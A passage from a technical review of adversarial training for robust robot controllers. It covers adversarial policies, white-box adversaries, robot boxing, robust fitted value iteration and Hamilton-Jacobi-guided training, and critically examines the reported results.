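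All of this concerns the controller's network. Gleave and colleagues did not analyse the adversary's network, so their adversary, like RARL's, is interpretable only in the weakest sense.

### Fine-tuning and the next adversary

The obvious repair is to train the runner further against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this for 20 million steps, as long as the adversary itself had trained. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. When they instead chose one of the two opponents at random for each game, the runner did about as well against the adversary and lost less of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57% of games, up from 48% before fine-tuning.

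They then froze the repaired runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. The repaired runners were therefore no more robust than the original when measured by their worst known opponents.

The new adversaries won differently, however, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as progress, because the adversary now had to interfere physically rather than just confuse the runner. Their evidence is one round of repair in one game. They expect further rounds to help, preferably with a growing pool of varied opponents, each trained for a long time against a fixed opponent.

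Both weaknesses are worth fixing even when nobody is hostile, because people sometimes lie on the floor, and a humanoid robot should not collapse when it sees them or trip over them. Penalising the adversary for unnatural postures would make its behaviour look more realistic but hide both faults.

### An adversary that reads the controller's network

Gleave and colleagues treated the controller as a black box. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) removed that restriction by giving the adversary some of the controller's internal computations at every time step, as well as the game state. These can be the probabilities of the controller's next actions, its estimate of the state's value, or the activations of its last hidden layer. The action probabilities help the adversary predict what the controller will do next. Because the game is zero-sum, the adversary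 can flip the sign of the controller's value estimate to get its own, and so skip much of its own learning.

They tested this with 20 separately trained controllers in a simulated football game where each player directs a team of eleven. Adversaries that could read the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and finished with better scores. Seeing only actions and values helped less, but still significantly.

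Outside a laboratory, this adversary nearly always fails the test of information. Casper and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain the network's parameters, most easily when the developer has published them. In the football game that might be enough, because both players observe the state of the pitch and a copy of the network would compute the same activations. It would not be enough against a walking robot, because the activations also depend on the robot's own joint speeds and contact forces, which an opponent can only estimate from outside. The opponent would also have to run the copy and respond within a single time step.

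The developer, though, always has access to the network and can use such an adversary as a test. A stronger adversary gives a tighter bound on the controller's worst-case score. Even after 50 million steps, black-box testing would have made the football controllers look safer than they were. The moves that beat them were all legal, and an ordinary opponent could have made them by luck.

Evidence that training against such adversaries produces more robust controllers is much weaker. The first version of *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reported an improvement on two simulated robots. The researchers trained each controller against adversaries that altered its actions, then tested it with the robot's mass and friction changed. Controllers trained against adversaries that could read the network earned an average reward of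 1,019 on HalfCheetah and 716 on Hopper, compared with 914 and 645 for those trained against black-box adversaries. Only the Hopper difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.009$, against 0.111 for HalfCheetah).

Casper and colleagues dropped this claim in the later version. Using a different training algorithm and more HalfCheetah controllers, they found no sign of a difference between the two kinds of adversary. Like the ARPL study, both versions leave out the worse-performing controllers, in this case half of them, which hides failed runs. Reading the network is a faster way to find faults, but so far it has not been shown to be any better for removing them.

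### Physical robot opponents in 2026

All of these opponents were simulated. Two boxing projects from 2026 put learned opponents on real humanoid robots by restricting how the opponents could move.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, found that robot boxers exploring freely with all 29 joints fall over before they learn any tactics. The team therefore trained a decoder on about half an hour of motion recorded from professional boxers and mirrored left to right. Each player chooses a point on a sphere of codes, and the decoder turns it into joint positions that suit the robot's current state. The disturbance set consists of the movements the decoder can produce. The team ran the trained policies on Unitree G1 robots.

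*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the choice further, to 17 commands such as a left hook, a step or a dodge. A separate network carries out each command to the end while keeping the robot balanced. The method repeatedly freezes the existing opponents, trains a new player to beat a mixture of them and adds that player to the pool. This is close to the remedy that Gleave and colleagues had proposed.

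These restrictions make the opponents easy to understand and keep their movements within what a robot can do. They also rule out the behaviour that exposed the runner's weakness in 2019, since no boxing command makes the opponent lie contorted on the ground. A controller trained only against these restricted opponents may still have that weakness.

Simulated boxing offers a hint that an unfamiliar opponent's movements can make a robot fall. X-Box beat RoboStriker in 97.6% of 16,384 bouts, and in 91% of all bouts it won because RoboStriker's robot fell. It won this way in 96% of bouts even when both sides used the G1, the robot for which Yin and colleagues had built RoboStriker. Liu and colleagues attribute the falls to a design in which one action serves both balance and tactics. They did not repeat the bouts with a masked controller, so it is unclear how many falls came from punches and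 how many from the opponent's unfamiliar movements.

Liu and colleagues held 18 bouts on hardware with the G1 and a second humanoid, the Agibot A3, and no robot fell. This is only mild evidence of robustness, because the robots fought less than in simulation. The G1 running X-Box spent 21.5% of its time punching, down from 45% in simulation, and stood idle for about half of each round. The external tracking system often lost sight of the robots, which then stopped attacking for safety. The robots also could not measure how hard they were hit.

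The robots also cooperated more than they would in a real contest. Each worked out where its own fists were and sent the positions to its opponent. A hostile robot would withhold them or send false ones, which would be the direct tampering with observations that Gleave and colleagues had set out to exclude.

*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabletop machine that comes closer to allowing their experiment on hardware. It has two motorised players for KLASK, a board game in which magnets under the table move the strikers. The machine costs less than $2,500 and resets itself after each goal. Its hardware limits how fast an opponent can change its behaviour. A striker at full speed needs 77 milliseconds to stop and another 111 to regain that speed in the other direction, about nine control steps in all.

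Players trained in simulation with idealised motors failed on the real table, even with domain randomisation. They succeeded without randomisation once the simulator used a motor model learned from 12.5 minutes of recorded movement. An opponent that can only move its own body is therefore realistic only if the simulated body responds as slowly as the real one. Training the opponent on the real table would avoid this problem, but the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used would take about 111 hours of continuous play at 50 control steps a second.

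## Robust fitted value iteration: worst-case disturbances in closed form

The adversaries in RARL and in the work of Gleave and colleagues needed long training, and nobody could tell afterwards whether a more harmful one existed. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) train only a value function network and compute every disturbance from its slope, so they need no adversary network. The worst disturbance pushes the state as hard as the disturbance set allows, in the direction where expected reward falls fastest. They tested the resulting controllers on two physical pendulums.

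### What the method assumes

The state $x$ of the robot must change as

$$\dot{x} = a(x;\theta) + B(x;\theta)\,u$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the state's rate of change, $u$ the controller's action and $\theta$ the physical parameters, such as masses and lengths. The term $a$ covers everything that happens without the motors, such as gravity, and $B$ converts motor commands into motion. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action enters linearly, so doubling a torque doubles its effect. Most robots made of rigid parts fit this form. The designer needs equations for $a$ and $B$ and approximate values for $\theta$.

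The reward must be a state term minus an action penalty, $r = q(x) - g(u)$, where $g$ rises more and more steeply as the action grows, so that there is always a single best action. The adversary's disturbance is a deterministic function of the current state.

### Down the slope of the value function

Suppose the adversary adds a disturbance $w$ directly to the state's rate of change. Over a short time $\Delta t$, the value $V$ changes by about

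$$\nabla V^{\top}\,(a + Bu + w)\,\Delta t$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the slope of the value function along each state variable. High values are good for the controller here, the opposite of the convention that Hu and colleagues use. Only one term contains $w$, so the adversary minimises $\nabla V^{\top} w$ over the disturbance set $W$. The controller uses the same gradient to choose the action $u$ that maximises $\nabla V^{\top} B u - g(u)$, so neither side needs its own network. The approximation becomes exact as the time step shrinks to zero, where $V$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the continuous-time condition for both sides playing optimally.

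In the other channels, a disturbance affects the state through the physics, so the adversary needs $z$, the slope of the value with respect to the disturbance.

| Channel | Disturbed motion | Slope $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| State | $a(x) + B(x)u + w$ | $\nabla V$ |
| Action | $a(x) + B(x)(u + w)$ | $B^{\top}\nabla V$ |
| Observation | $a(x+w) + B(x+w)u$ | $\big(\tfrac{\partial a}{\partial x} + \tfrac{\partial B}{\partial x}u\big)^{\top}\nabla V$ |
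| Physical parameters | $a(x;\theta+w) + B(x;\theta+w)u$ | $\big(\tfrac{\partial a}{\partial \theta} + \tfrac{\partial B}{\partial \theta}u\big)^{\top}\nabla V$ |

The action channel is the most realistic of the four, since a motor can deliver more or less than the controller commands. The state channel is meant to cover physics that the simulator leaves out. But, like ARPL, it can move a joint without any force, for example by making a pendulum's angle change at a rate that differs from its angular speed.

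In the observation formula, Lutter and colleagues shift the state inside the physics and leave the controller's reading unchanged. This is equivalent to a sensor error only if the error is constant, though they treat the two as identical. This adversary's error varies with the state, so it can change how the robot moves even with the motors off, which a faulty sensor cannot do.

The parameter formula uses the slope at the nominal parameters, so it is exact only for parameters that enter the equations linearly. Lutter and colleagues also assume that disturbances to the observations or parameters hardly change $B$. Without this assumption, they could not solve for the controller's action.

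### Why the shape of the disturbance set matters

The slope gives the adversary a direction, and the disturbance set determines which disturbance it applies. Lutter and colleagues use one set that limits each coordinate separately, which they call bounding the "amplitude", and another that limits the overall length of the disturbance, which they call bounding the "signal energy". This second limit applies separately at each instant, so the adversary can use all of it throughout the run. Engineers normally use "signal energy" for a total over time, and a limit on that total would give the adversary an allowance that runs out.

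With separate limits, the worst disturbance in coordinate $i$ is

$$w_i = \mu_i - \Delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the middle of the allowed range and $\Delta_i$ half its width. With a limit $\alpha$ on the length, it is

$$w = -\alpha\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The table shows an example in which an adversary can push a hovering drone along two axes, east and north. The separate limits are 1 newton along each axis, and the overall limit is also 1 newton. The slope is the change in value per second for each newton of push, and the last number in each cell is the resulting change in value per second.

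| Slope (east, north) | Separate limits | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (−1, −1), −7 | (−0.8, −0.6), −5 |
| (4, 0.1) | (−1, −1), −4.1 | (−1.00, −0.025), −4.0 |
| (4, −0.1) | (−1, +1), −4.1 | (−1.00, +0.025), −4.0 |

The slope barely changes between the last two rows, but under separate limits the northward push jumps by 2 newtons, from one extreme to the other, because that adversary is bang-bang. Under the overall limit, the northward push changes by 0.05 newtons, because that adversary's push turns smoothly with the slope.

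This happens because the harm, $z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2$, is linear in the disturbance. A straight line over an interval has its lowest point at one end, so an intermediate push, such as half a newton, is best only if the slope is exactly zero, in which case every push is equally good. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) give the same explanation in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* for controllers that switch between extreme actions when their reward includes no penalty for acting.

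Separate limits also let the adversary push every coordinate to its limit at once. With twelve joints, the combined disturbance is then $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times as large as the limit on one joint, which makes the test on combination harder to pass.

An overall limit still produces bang-bang disturbances when the disturbance has only one coordinate. Its length is then its absolute value, so the two formulas give the same result. This applies to the action channel of both physical pendulums, since each has a single motor.

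Penalising the adversary for the force it uses, instead of setting a hard limit, removes the jumps. Morimoto and Doya had already derived the worst disturbance from the value function this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the conference paper that preceded their 2005 article, using a penalty of $\gamma^2 w^2$ (their $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). Their disturbance is $-z/(2\gamma^2)$, which shrinks gradually to zero as the slope flattens. But it has no maximum, so a steep enough slope can produce a force of any size.

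### The algorithm

Robust fitted value iteration (rFVI) repeats four steps:

1. Take a large set of states. The offline version samples them evenly from the whole range of possible states.
2. At each state, compute the slope of the current value network, and from it the controller's action and the disturbances in all four channels.
3. Simulate the motion under both, add up the rewards, and add the network's value for the state reached at the end.
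4. Fit the network to these totals.

A separate online version uses the states that the current controller visits. This kind of iteration provably converges when the value function is a table with an entry for each of finitely many states. The proof fails once a network has to be fitted, as Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, a longer account by the same group.

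Lutter and colleagues limited each physical parameter to 15% above or below its nominal value and used overall limits for the other three channels. During training, they randomly varied the size of the disturbances in those three channels so that the controllers would not overfit to a single worst case. The controllers therefore did not train against the exact worst case given by the formulas.

### Results on physical pendulums

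The task was to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it. On the cart-pole, a motor drives a cart along a track with a 127-gram rod hanging from the cart. On the Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm with a 24-gram rod hanging freely from its end. Lutter and colleagues trained all the controllers in simulation, using the manufacturer's parameters.

The table shows results on the unmodified hardware. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the ranges are two standard deviations. Continuous fitted value iteration (cFVI) is the same method without an adversary. The SAC and PPO controllers are the versions trained from uniformly random rod angles.

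| Method | Cart-pole: success | Cart-pole: reward | Furuta: success | Furuta: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFVI | 100% | −74 ± 40 | 100% | −278 ± 34 |
| cFVI | 73% | −144 ± 210 | 100% | −82 ± 8 |
| SAC with domain randomisation | 40% | −296 ± 419 | 100% | −92 ± 64 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 40% | −144 ± 16 | 100% | −81 ± 11 |

The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per method. The cart-pole gap between rFVI and cFVI would then come from four failures.

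Lutter and colleagues got clearer evidence by attaching weights or counterweights of up to 5 grams to the Furuta rod, about a fifth of its mass and more than the 15% used in training. With rFVI, the rod followed nearly the same path whatever the weight. Once the added weight reached 3 grams, cFVI failed several swings before succeeding, and the controllers trained with domain randomisation began to fail. On the cart-pole, rFVI failed slightly more often with added weight, because of play in the cart's gears.

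Because rFVI and cFVI differ only in the adversary, comparing them shows the adversary's effect more directly than the tests of RARL did. The comparison still lacks a version of the method trained with random disturbances of the same size. Some of the robustness also came from other parts of the method, since cFVI, trained on one fixed model without an adversary, did about as well overall as the standard algorithms with domain randomisation. Lutter and colleagues attribute this to training on the whole range of states.

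The rFVI controller is robust because it is stiff, applying close to the maximum voltage as soon as the rod strays from its path. On the cart-pole this helped, because strong actions overcame the static friction that made the cart oscillate under cFVI. On the Furuta pendulum, small delays in the control loop made the controller switch rapidly between strong actions while balancing. Balancing accounted for about 90% of its action cost, compared with 10% for cFVI, which explains its poor reward in the table. During the swing-up alone, rFVI scored better than cFVI. None of the four channels included a delay, so training did not make the controller tolerant of one. In the longer account, Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimisation a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

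The online version failed to learn either task with the same disturbance limits. It began to fail at about 30% of those limits on the cart-pole and 10% on the Furuta pendulum. The adversary kept the rod from ever balancing, so the controller never found the reward for balancing it and often settled on doing nothing to avoid the penalty for acting. The offline version solved both tasks at the full limits, which shows that the disturbances were too strong only for a controller that had to discover the solution by exploring. But the offline version has to cover the whole range of states, which is feasible for these pendulums, with their four state variables, but not for a walking robot.

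### Tracing a disturbance, and errors in the slope

An engineer can check any disturbance in this method by hand. In the drone example, the adversary pushes west because each newton of westward push lowers the value by 4 per second, and it pushes with 1 newton because that is the limit. The formula also guarantees that no other disturbance in the set would lower the fitted value function faster, at least in the state and action channels. This verification is limited because it does not test whether the fitted value function is right.

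Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, points out that the slope of a learned value function is "inherently uncertain". A network can have accurate values but badly wrong slopes. Suppose the true value rises with a slope of 0.5, and the network's error is a small ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$. The value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the slope is wrong by up to 1, so the learned slope repeatedly changes sign. A bang-bang adversary would reverse its full force at each change, even though the true slope is always positive. Qi lets the adversary alter the slope as well, within a small range, so that the controller accounts for errors in it.

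Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoid computing the slope. Since a bang-bang disturbance depends only on the slope's sign, they simulate one step with the disturbance at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, and compare the values of the two resulting states. If those states are 0.1 apart in the example above, the true difference in value is 0.05 and the ripple can change it by at most 0.02, so the comparison gives the correct sign. When the states are much closer together, the ripple can still make the sign wrong. Feng and colleagues then train networks to imitate the resulting actions and disturbances. They tested the method on problems with up to 80 state variables and on a physical model car.

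Their approach also relies less on a known model, because it requires only a simulator that can compute the next state. Lutter and colleagues need the model's equations, and for observations and parameters they also need derivatives. These derivatives do not exist at the moment a walking robot's foot hits the ground and its speed changes abruptly.

### When the worst case has no physical cause

Even with a correct slope and a perfect model, the disturbances would not be physically realisable. The parameter channel can change too quickly, as mass does in ARPL. Its limits are separate, and Lutter and colleagues did not apply the random scaling to it, so the Furuta rod's mass can jump between 20.4 and 27.6 grams within 2 milliseconds.

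The jumps occur because the disturbance set doesn't limit how fast the disturbance can change. For a force, one way to limit the rate is to make the force's current strength part of the state and let the adversary choose only how fast it changes. By the same argument, the rate of change is then bang-bang, and the force itself rises and falls in ramps. But each force adds a state variable, and the offline version of rFVI already has to sample the whole range of states.

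## Hamilton-Jacobi-guided training: disturbances computed from a physical model

In rFVI, errors in the value network become errors in the adversary. Hamilton-Jacobi-guided adversarial reinforcement learning (HJARL), which Hu and colleagues published in September 2024, avoids this by solving for the value function on a grid of states before training starts. Its only networks are the controller and its critic, which are trained with PPO.

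Hu and colleagues complain that learned adversaries lack theoretical interpretability and may produce implausible disturbances. They cite a survey of learning methods for robot control, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), for both complaints. The survey supports the first complaint. Brunke and colleagues write that recent robust reinforcement learning seeks empirical results "at the expense of theoretical guarantees", and they list the interpretability of learned controllers among the obstacles to using them on real robots. Their account of RARL does not discuss whether an adversary's disturbances are plausible, but the second complaint is still fair because RARL limits only the size of its forces.

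Brunke and colleagues also sort methods into three levels of safety. At level I, training only encourages safe behaviour. At level II, the safety limits hold with a stated probability, and at level III they always hold. RARL belongs to level I. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the theory behind HJARL, can reach level II or III if real disturbances stay within known bounds. Brunke and colleagues count such assumptions among the field's open problems because engineers can rarely check them before the robot operates.

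### Working backwards from failure

Reachability analysis starts from the states that count as failure and works backwards to find every state from which the disturbance can force the system into failure. Engineers call this set of states the backward reachable tube. From any state outside it, the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance in the disturbance set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where the tube contains every combination of positions and headings from which one aircraft could force a conflict, however well the other steers.

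A drone that tilts about only one axis is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose its motors can accelerate the tilt by up to 10 radians per second squared and the disturbance by up to 4, and the drone fails at a tilt of 1 radian, about 57 degrees. With tilt $\theta$ and tilt rate $\omega$, the motion is

$$\dot{\theta} = \omega, \qquad \dot{\omega} = u + d, \qquad |u| \le 10,\quad |d| \le 4$$

When the drone is tipping towards the limit, the worst disturbance pushes along the motion with 4 and the best controller brakes with 10. The tilt rate then falls by 6 radians per second every second, and the drone tips through another $\omega^2/12$ radians before it stops. The furthest tilt that the disturbance can force, measured from the limit, is

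$$V(\theta, \omega) = \theta + \frac{\omega^2}{12} - 1$$

High values are bad for the controller here, which reverses the convention in rFVI. Suppose the drone is tipping at 3 radians per second. At a tilt of 0.2 radians, $V = -0.05$ and the controller is sure to win. At 0.4 radians, $V = 0.15$ and the adversary is sure to win, although in still air the drone would stop tipping safely at 0.85 radians. The states where $V = 0$ form the boundary between the two winning regions.

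Most systems have no such formula, so engineers solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation numerically. In a game without a time limit, the equation requires that, as long as the decisive moment is still to come,

$$\min_{u}\,\max_{d}\; \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x, u, d) = 0$$

So $V$ stays constant while both sides play their best. The drone's value function satisfies this condition. Its slope is $(1, \omega/6)$ and the state changes at the rate $(\omega, u + d)$, so the left-hand side is $\omega + \tfrac{\omega}{6}(-10 + 4) = 0$.

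Hu and colleagues use a version with a time limit and a target that one player tries to reach:

$$\max\Big\{\min\Big\{\tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_u \max_d \nabla V^{\top} f,\;\; \ell(x) - V\Big\},\;\; g(x) - V\Big\} = 0$$

The function $\ell$ is zero or negative inside the target, and $g$ is positive inside the forbidden region. The term with $\ell$ keeps $V$ from rising above $\ell$, so a player who has reached the target has won. The term with $g$ keeps $V$ from falling below $g$, so a player who enters the forbidden region has lost, even if they later reach the target. Wherever $V$ is negative, the player who chooses $u$ is sure to reach the target in time.

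In this theory, the disturbance can respond at every instant to the controller's current action. Bansal and colleagues do not assume that real disturbances do this, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case even if it could arise only by chance. HJARL trains the controller against that worst case in every episode.

### Why the grid stops at six variables

A numerical solver stores the value function on a grid over all the state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs about 6 million values, and one with six needs about 16 billion, or some 60 gigabytes. Twelve variables would need about $2 \times 10^{20}$ values, or roughly a billion terabytes.

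Hu and colleagues therefore solve a smaller game for the quadrotor. It includes the roll, pitch and yaw angles and their rates of change, but leaves out position and velocity. The controller still trains on the full twelve-variable model of the quadrotor, but the adversary bases its disturbances only on the six variables in the smaller game.

### The two stages of training

In the first stage, before any learning, Hu and colleagues choose a series of increasing disturbance limits and solve the equation once for each, using a numerical toolbox called OptimizedDP. This gives them a set of value functions for adversaries ranging from weak to strong.

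The second stage is ordinary PPO training with disturbances:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws one value function from the store.
2. At every step, it finds the disturbance that raises this function fastest, within the corresponding limit, and adds it to the controller's action.
3. After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the controller.

Each experiment continues this way for 10 million steps. Hu and colleagues draw from a Boltzmann distribution to raise the adversary's strength gradually, because a very strong adversary would overwhelm an untrained controller. Since the value functions never change, the controller faces a fixed set of opponents, whereas RARL's adversary keeps learning. Hu and colleagues say HJARL converges faster and needs less tuning than methods that train adversary networks, but they give no learning curves to support this.

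The disturbances have most of the same physical faults as those in rFVI, including torques that can reverse within one step. Limiting how fast the torques can change would add three variables to the quadrotor's game, bringing the total to nine, which is too many for the grid.

### A pursuit game with a known winner

Hu and colleagues first tested HJARL on a game with four variables, which the toolbox can solve completely. The adversary plays an attacker trying to reach a destination, and the controller plays a defender trying to catch it first. Both are points that can change direction instantly, and the defender is one and a half times as fast as the attacker. Solving the equation gives the attacker's winning region, the set of starting positions from which it can reach the destination however well the defender plays. From every other position, a perfect defender is sure to catch it.

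The attacker's disturbance is its direction of travel. A real hostile opponent could choose this direction, since it can see where the defender is. Reachability analysis suits such an opponent better than it suits wind, which has no goal.

In training, however, the attacker follows the solution of the game only inside its winning region, where it is sure to win. Outside that region, where a good defender could still catch it, the slope of the value function is almost zero, so an attacker that followed the slope would stand still. Hu and colleagues therefore computed another value function for an attacker with no defender in the arena, and used it to keep the attacker moving towards the destination. From these positions, the attacker ignores the defender. The computed game still matters when the defender makes a mistake that lets the attacker into its winning region, because the attacker then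 plays the computed best moves.

### Comparing the critic with the computed region

The reward was 200 for a capture and −200 if the attacker arrived, minus a penalty for the distance between the two players. A well-trained critic should therefore predict low rewards inside the attacker's winning region and high ones outside it. Hu and colleagues plotted each critic's predictions as heatmaps for two defender positions and overlaid the computed boundary of that region. HJARL's low-value areas largely coincided with the winning region, while the match was worse for RARL and for robust adversarial populations (RAP), a variant that trains several adversaries. They attribute the worse match to adversaries that change during training, which leaves the critic without a fixed game to learn.

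This check is useful because it compares a network with an answer computed without one. Hu and colleagues suggest using the critic as a rough map of where the attacker wins and as a test of whether training has converged. But HJARL's attacker takes its moves from the same solution that supplies the boundary. The match therefore shows that the critic has learned the outcome of the games it was trained on, which is easier than discovering the worst attacker. Hu and colleagues also judged the match by eye and did not measure the overlap.

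A critic that matches the boundary does not mean the defender is better. Hu and colleagues played games with the attacker starting at points 0.05 units apart across the whole map. The HJARL and RAP defenders both captured the attacker from nearly all the starting points where the theory predicts capture, even though RAP uses no physical model. RARL's defender failed in some areas where it should have won.

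### Seven games with real robots

The physical version used two TurtleBot3s, small wheeled robots that have to turn before moving in a new direction, in an arena two metres square. Each robot has three state variables, so the game has six. A full solution with all its time steps takes about 120 gigabytes, which Hu and colleagues considered impractical. Instead, they controlled the attacker with the solution for an attacker on its own, both in training and in one set of tests. A person drove the attacker in the other set.

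| Defender trained with | Captures against the computed attacker | Captures against a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| RAP | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| RARL | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that HJARL is robust and efficient, but seven games are too few to rank the methods. If HJARL and RARL were equally good, a gap as large as 6 to 4 would arise by chance more than half the time. HJARL's defender also had an advantage against the computed attacker because it had trained against that attacker.

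All seven games started outside the attacker's winning region, so a perfect defender would have won every one. Each of the three defenders lost two more games to the human driver than to the computed attacker. The human was apparently the more harmful opponent, as one would expect if the computed attacker ignores the defender. The simplification that made the game small enough to use also removed the competition between attacker and defender.

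### Quadrotor results: 702 steps against 287

The quadrotor had to stay in the air near a destination for up to 1,000 steps. Hu and colleagues tested each controller under three kinds of disturbance, added to two of the drone's control actions. For "random HJ" disturbances, they drew a value function from HJARL's own store. Random disturbances changed at every step, and constant ones stayed the same for a whole episode. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps over 30 episodes, ten for each of three random seeds.

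| Controller | Random HJ | Random | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 702 ± 454 | 901 ± 295 | 677 ± 457 |
| PPO without an adversary | 287 ± 430 | 968 ± 171 | 638 ± 474 |
| RARL | 253 ± 408 | 738 ± 433 | 313 ± 449 |
| RAP | 257 ± 411 | 802 ± 394 | 675 ± 458 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the large spreads to how easily the drone crashes under poor control. The spreads are close to the largest possible for these means. Spreads that large occur when nearly every episode either runs to the end or stops almost at once. If that happened here, HJARL's controller completed about 21 of the 30 episodes under its own disturbances, and plain PPO completed about 8. This difference is probably real, although the experiment used only three seeds.

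Under random disturbances, the same calculation gives about 27 completed episodes for HJARL and 29 for PPO. Under constant disturbances, it gives 20 and 19. Both differences are too small to mean much. HJARL therefore has a clear advantage only under the kind of disturbance it trained on, which the other controllers had never encountered. The tests show that this training did little harm under other disturbances, but not that it helped.

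RARL did worst in every column. Hu and colleagues suggest that its adversary may have overfitted to the training conditions or become stuck in a local minimum. They did not train a PPO controller under random disturbances of the same size as HJARL's, so it is unclear how much of HJARL's advantage comes from computing the disturbances and how much from their size.

### When the disturbance is stronger than the controller

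Hu and colleagues raised the quadrotor's disturbance limit in 21 steps, from zero to twice the controller's limit. In the upper half of this range, the disturbance can be stronger than the controller. The one-axis drone illustrates this. Its motors can supply an angular acceleration of 10 radians per second squared, and the table shows the outcome of the worst disturbance as the disturbance limit rises.

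| Disturbance limit as a share of the control limit | Braking left to the controller (rad/s²) | Further tilt before stopping from 1 rad/s | Time to topple from upright and at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.05 rad | Does not topple |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 rad | Does not topple |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 rad | Does not topple |
| 1 | 0 | Cannot stop | Does not topple |
| 1.1 | −1 | Cannot stop | 1.4 s |
| 2 | −10 | Cannot stop | 0.45 s |

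At parity, a perfect controller can hold a drone that is exactly at rest, but it cannot stop one that is already moving. Above parity, the controller's winning region disappears. A steady push in one direction tips the drone over even if the controller resists with full force from the start, so the adversary doesn't need to observe the state or time its pushes.

In HJARL's simplified quadrotor, the disturbance torques act on the same three axes as the control torques, so the same arithmetic applies to each axis, apart from small terms that couple the axes when the drone spins. Ten of the 21 limits are above parity. In an episode with one of these limits, even the best controller could only delay the crash against the worst-case disturbance, so a bad score does not show that the controller is poor.

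Hu and colleagues say they chose a series of rising disturbance limits so that the controller would generalise, and set the highest at a value that is physically feasible and of the same order of magnitude as the control input. Their model-based approach keeps disturbances within whatever bound the designer enters, as does clipping the output of RARL's adversary network. It therefore guarantees physically feasible disturbances, as they claim, only if that bound is feasible.

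A designer could instead derive the disturbance limit from a physical cause, such as wind. A wind of 13 metres per second exerts 3 newtons on the one-kilogram drone from the first section. If that force acts 2 centimetres from the centre of mass, its torque is 0.06 newton-metres. If the motors sit 15 centimetres from the centre and one can produce 4.9 newtons more than the motor opposite, the controller can apply about 0.74 newton-metres. The limit for wind would then be about 8% of the control limit. For the wind's torque to reach twice the control limit, the same force would have to act half a metre from the centre, well beyond the ends of the arms.

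Some faults are large enough, such as the motors jamming at full torque in one direction while the controller commands full torque in the other. The actual torque then differs from the commanded torque by twice the control limit. This can happen, but no controller could save the drone from it.

### Worst for the simplified game

HJARL's value function assumes a perfect controller and covers only the drone's orientation, so even below parity its disturbance is the worst one only under those conditions. The controller in training makes mistakes and also has to keep the drone near a destination. HJARL's adversary can't exploit those mistakes, because the value function contains no information about them.

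Suppose a half-trained controller brakes at full strength when the drone tips to the right but at only a third of full strength when it tips to the left. In the one-axis example, a third of full strength is 3.3 radians per second squared, which is less than the disturbance of 4, so a steady push to the left would topple the drone. The value function is symmetric because it is computed for a perfect controller, which brakes equally well on both sides. When the drone tips to the right, HJARL's adversary therefore pushes to the right, where this controller is strong. It would expose the weakness only when the drone tipped to the left. A best response, like the adversary Gleave and colleagues trained against their frozen runner, would push to the left from the start.

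The quadrotor results also suggest that the computed disturbances were not the true worst case. If the random HJ test draws evenly from the 21 value functions, about 14 of the 30 episodes should use limits above parity, where the worst disturbance would make any controller crash. HJARL's controller seems to have crashed in only about nine, so it probably survived some episodes in which the worst disturbance would have made it crash. However, the limits in the simplified game may not correspond exactly to the simulator's control actions.

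One alternative is to search for disturbances tailored to a particular controller. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) also starts from reachability analysis, but it reduces the two-player game to a single-player one, where an optimiser looks for the most harmful disturbance. The method then injects that disturbance while an expert controller is acting, to collect training examples from dangerous states. It needs no grid, but it doesn't produce the map of winning regions that made it possible to check HJARL's critic.

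### Solvers for larger systems

Hu and colleagues proposed learning approximations of the value function to handle systems with more than six variables. The usual starting point is DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a network that takes the state and time as inputs (*Estimation-Aware Reachability*, 2026). Training reduces how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The computing resources required then depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of variables.

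In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to games with a strong adversary. Their network learns from both the equation and simulated games in which one player searches for good moves while the other follows the current value function. They tested it on a six-variable pursuit game between two TurtleBots, where they could compare the result with a grid solution. The learned region scored 0.997 for agreement with the grid solution, where 1 is perfect.

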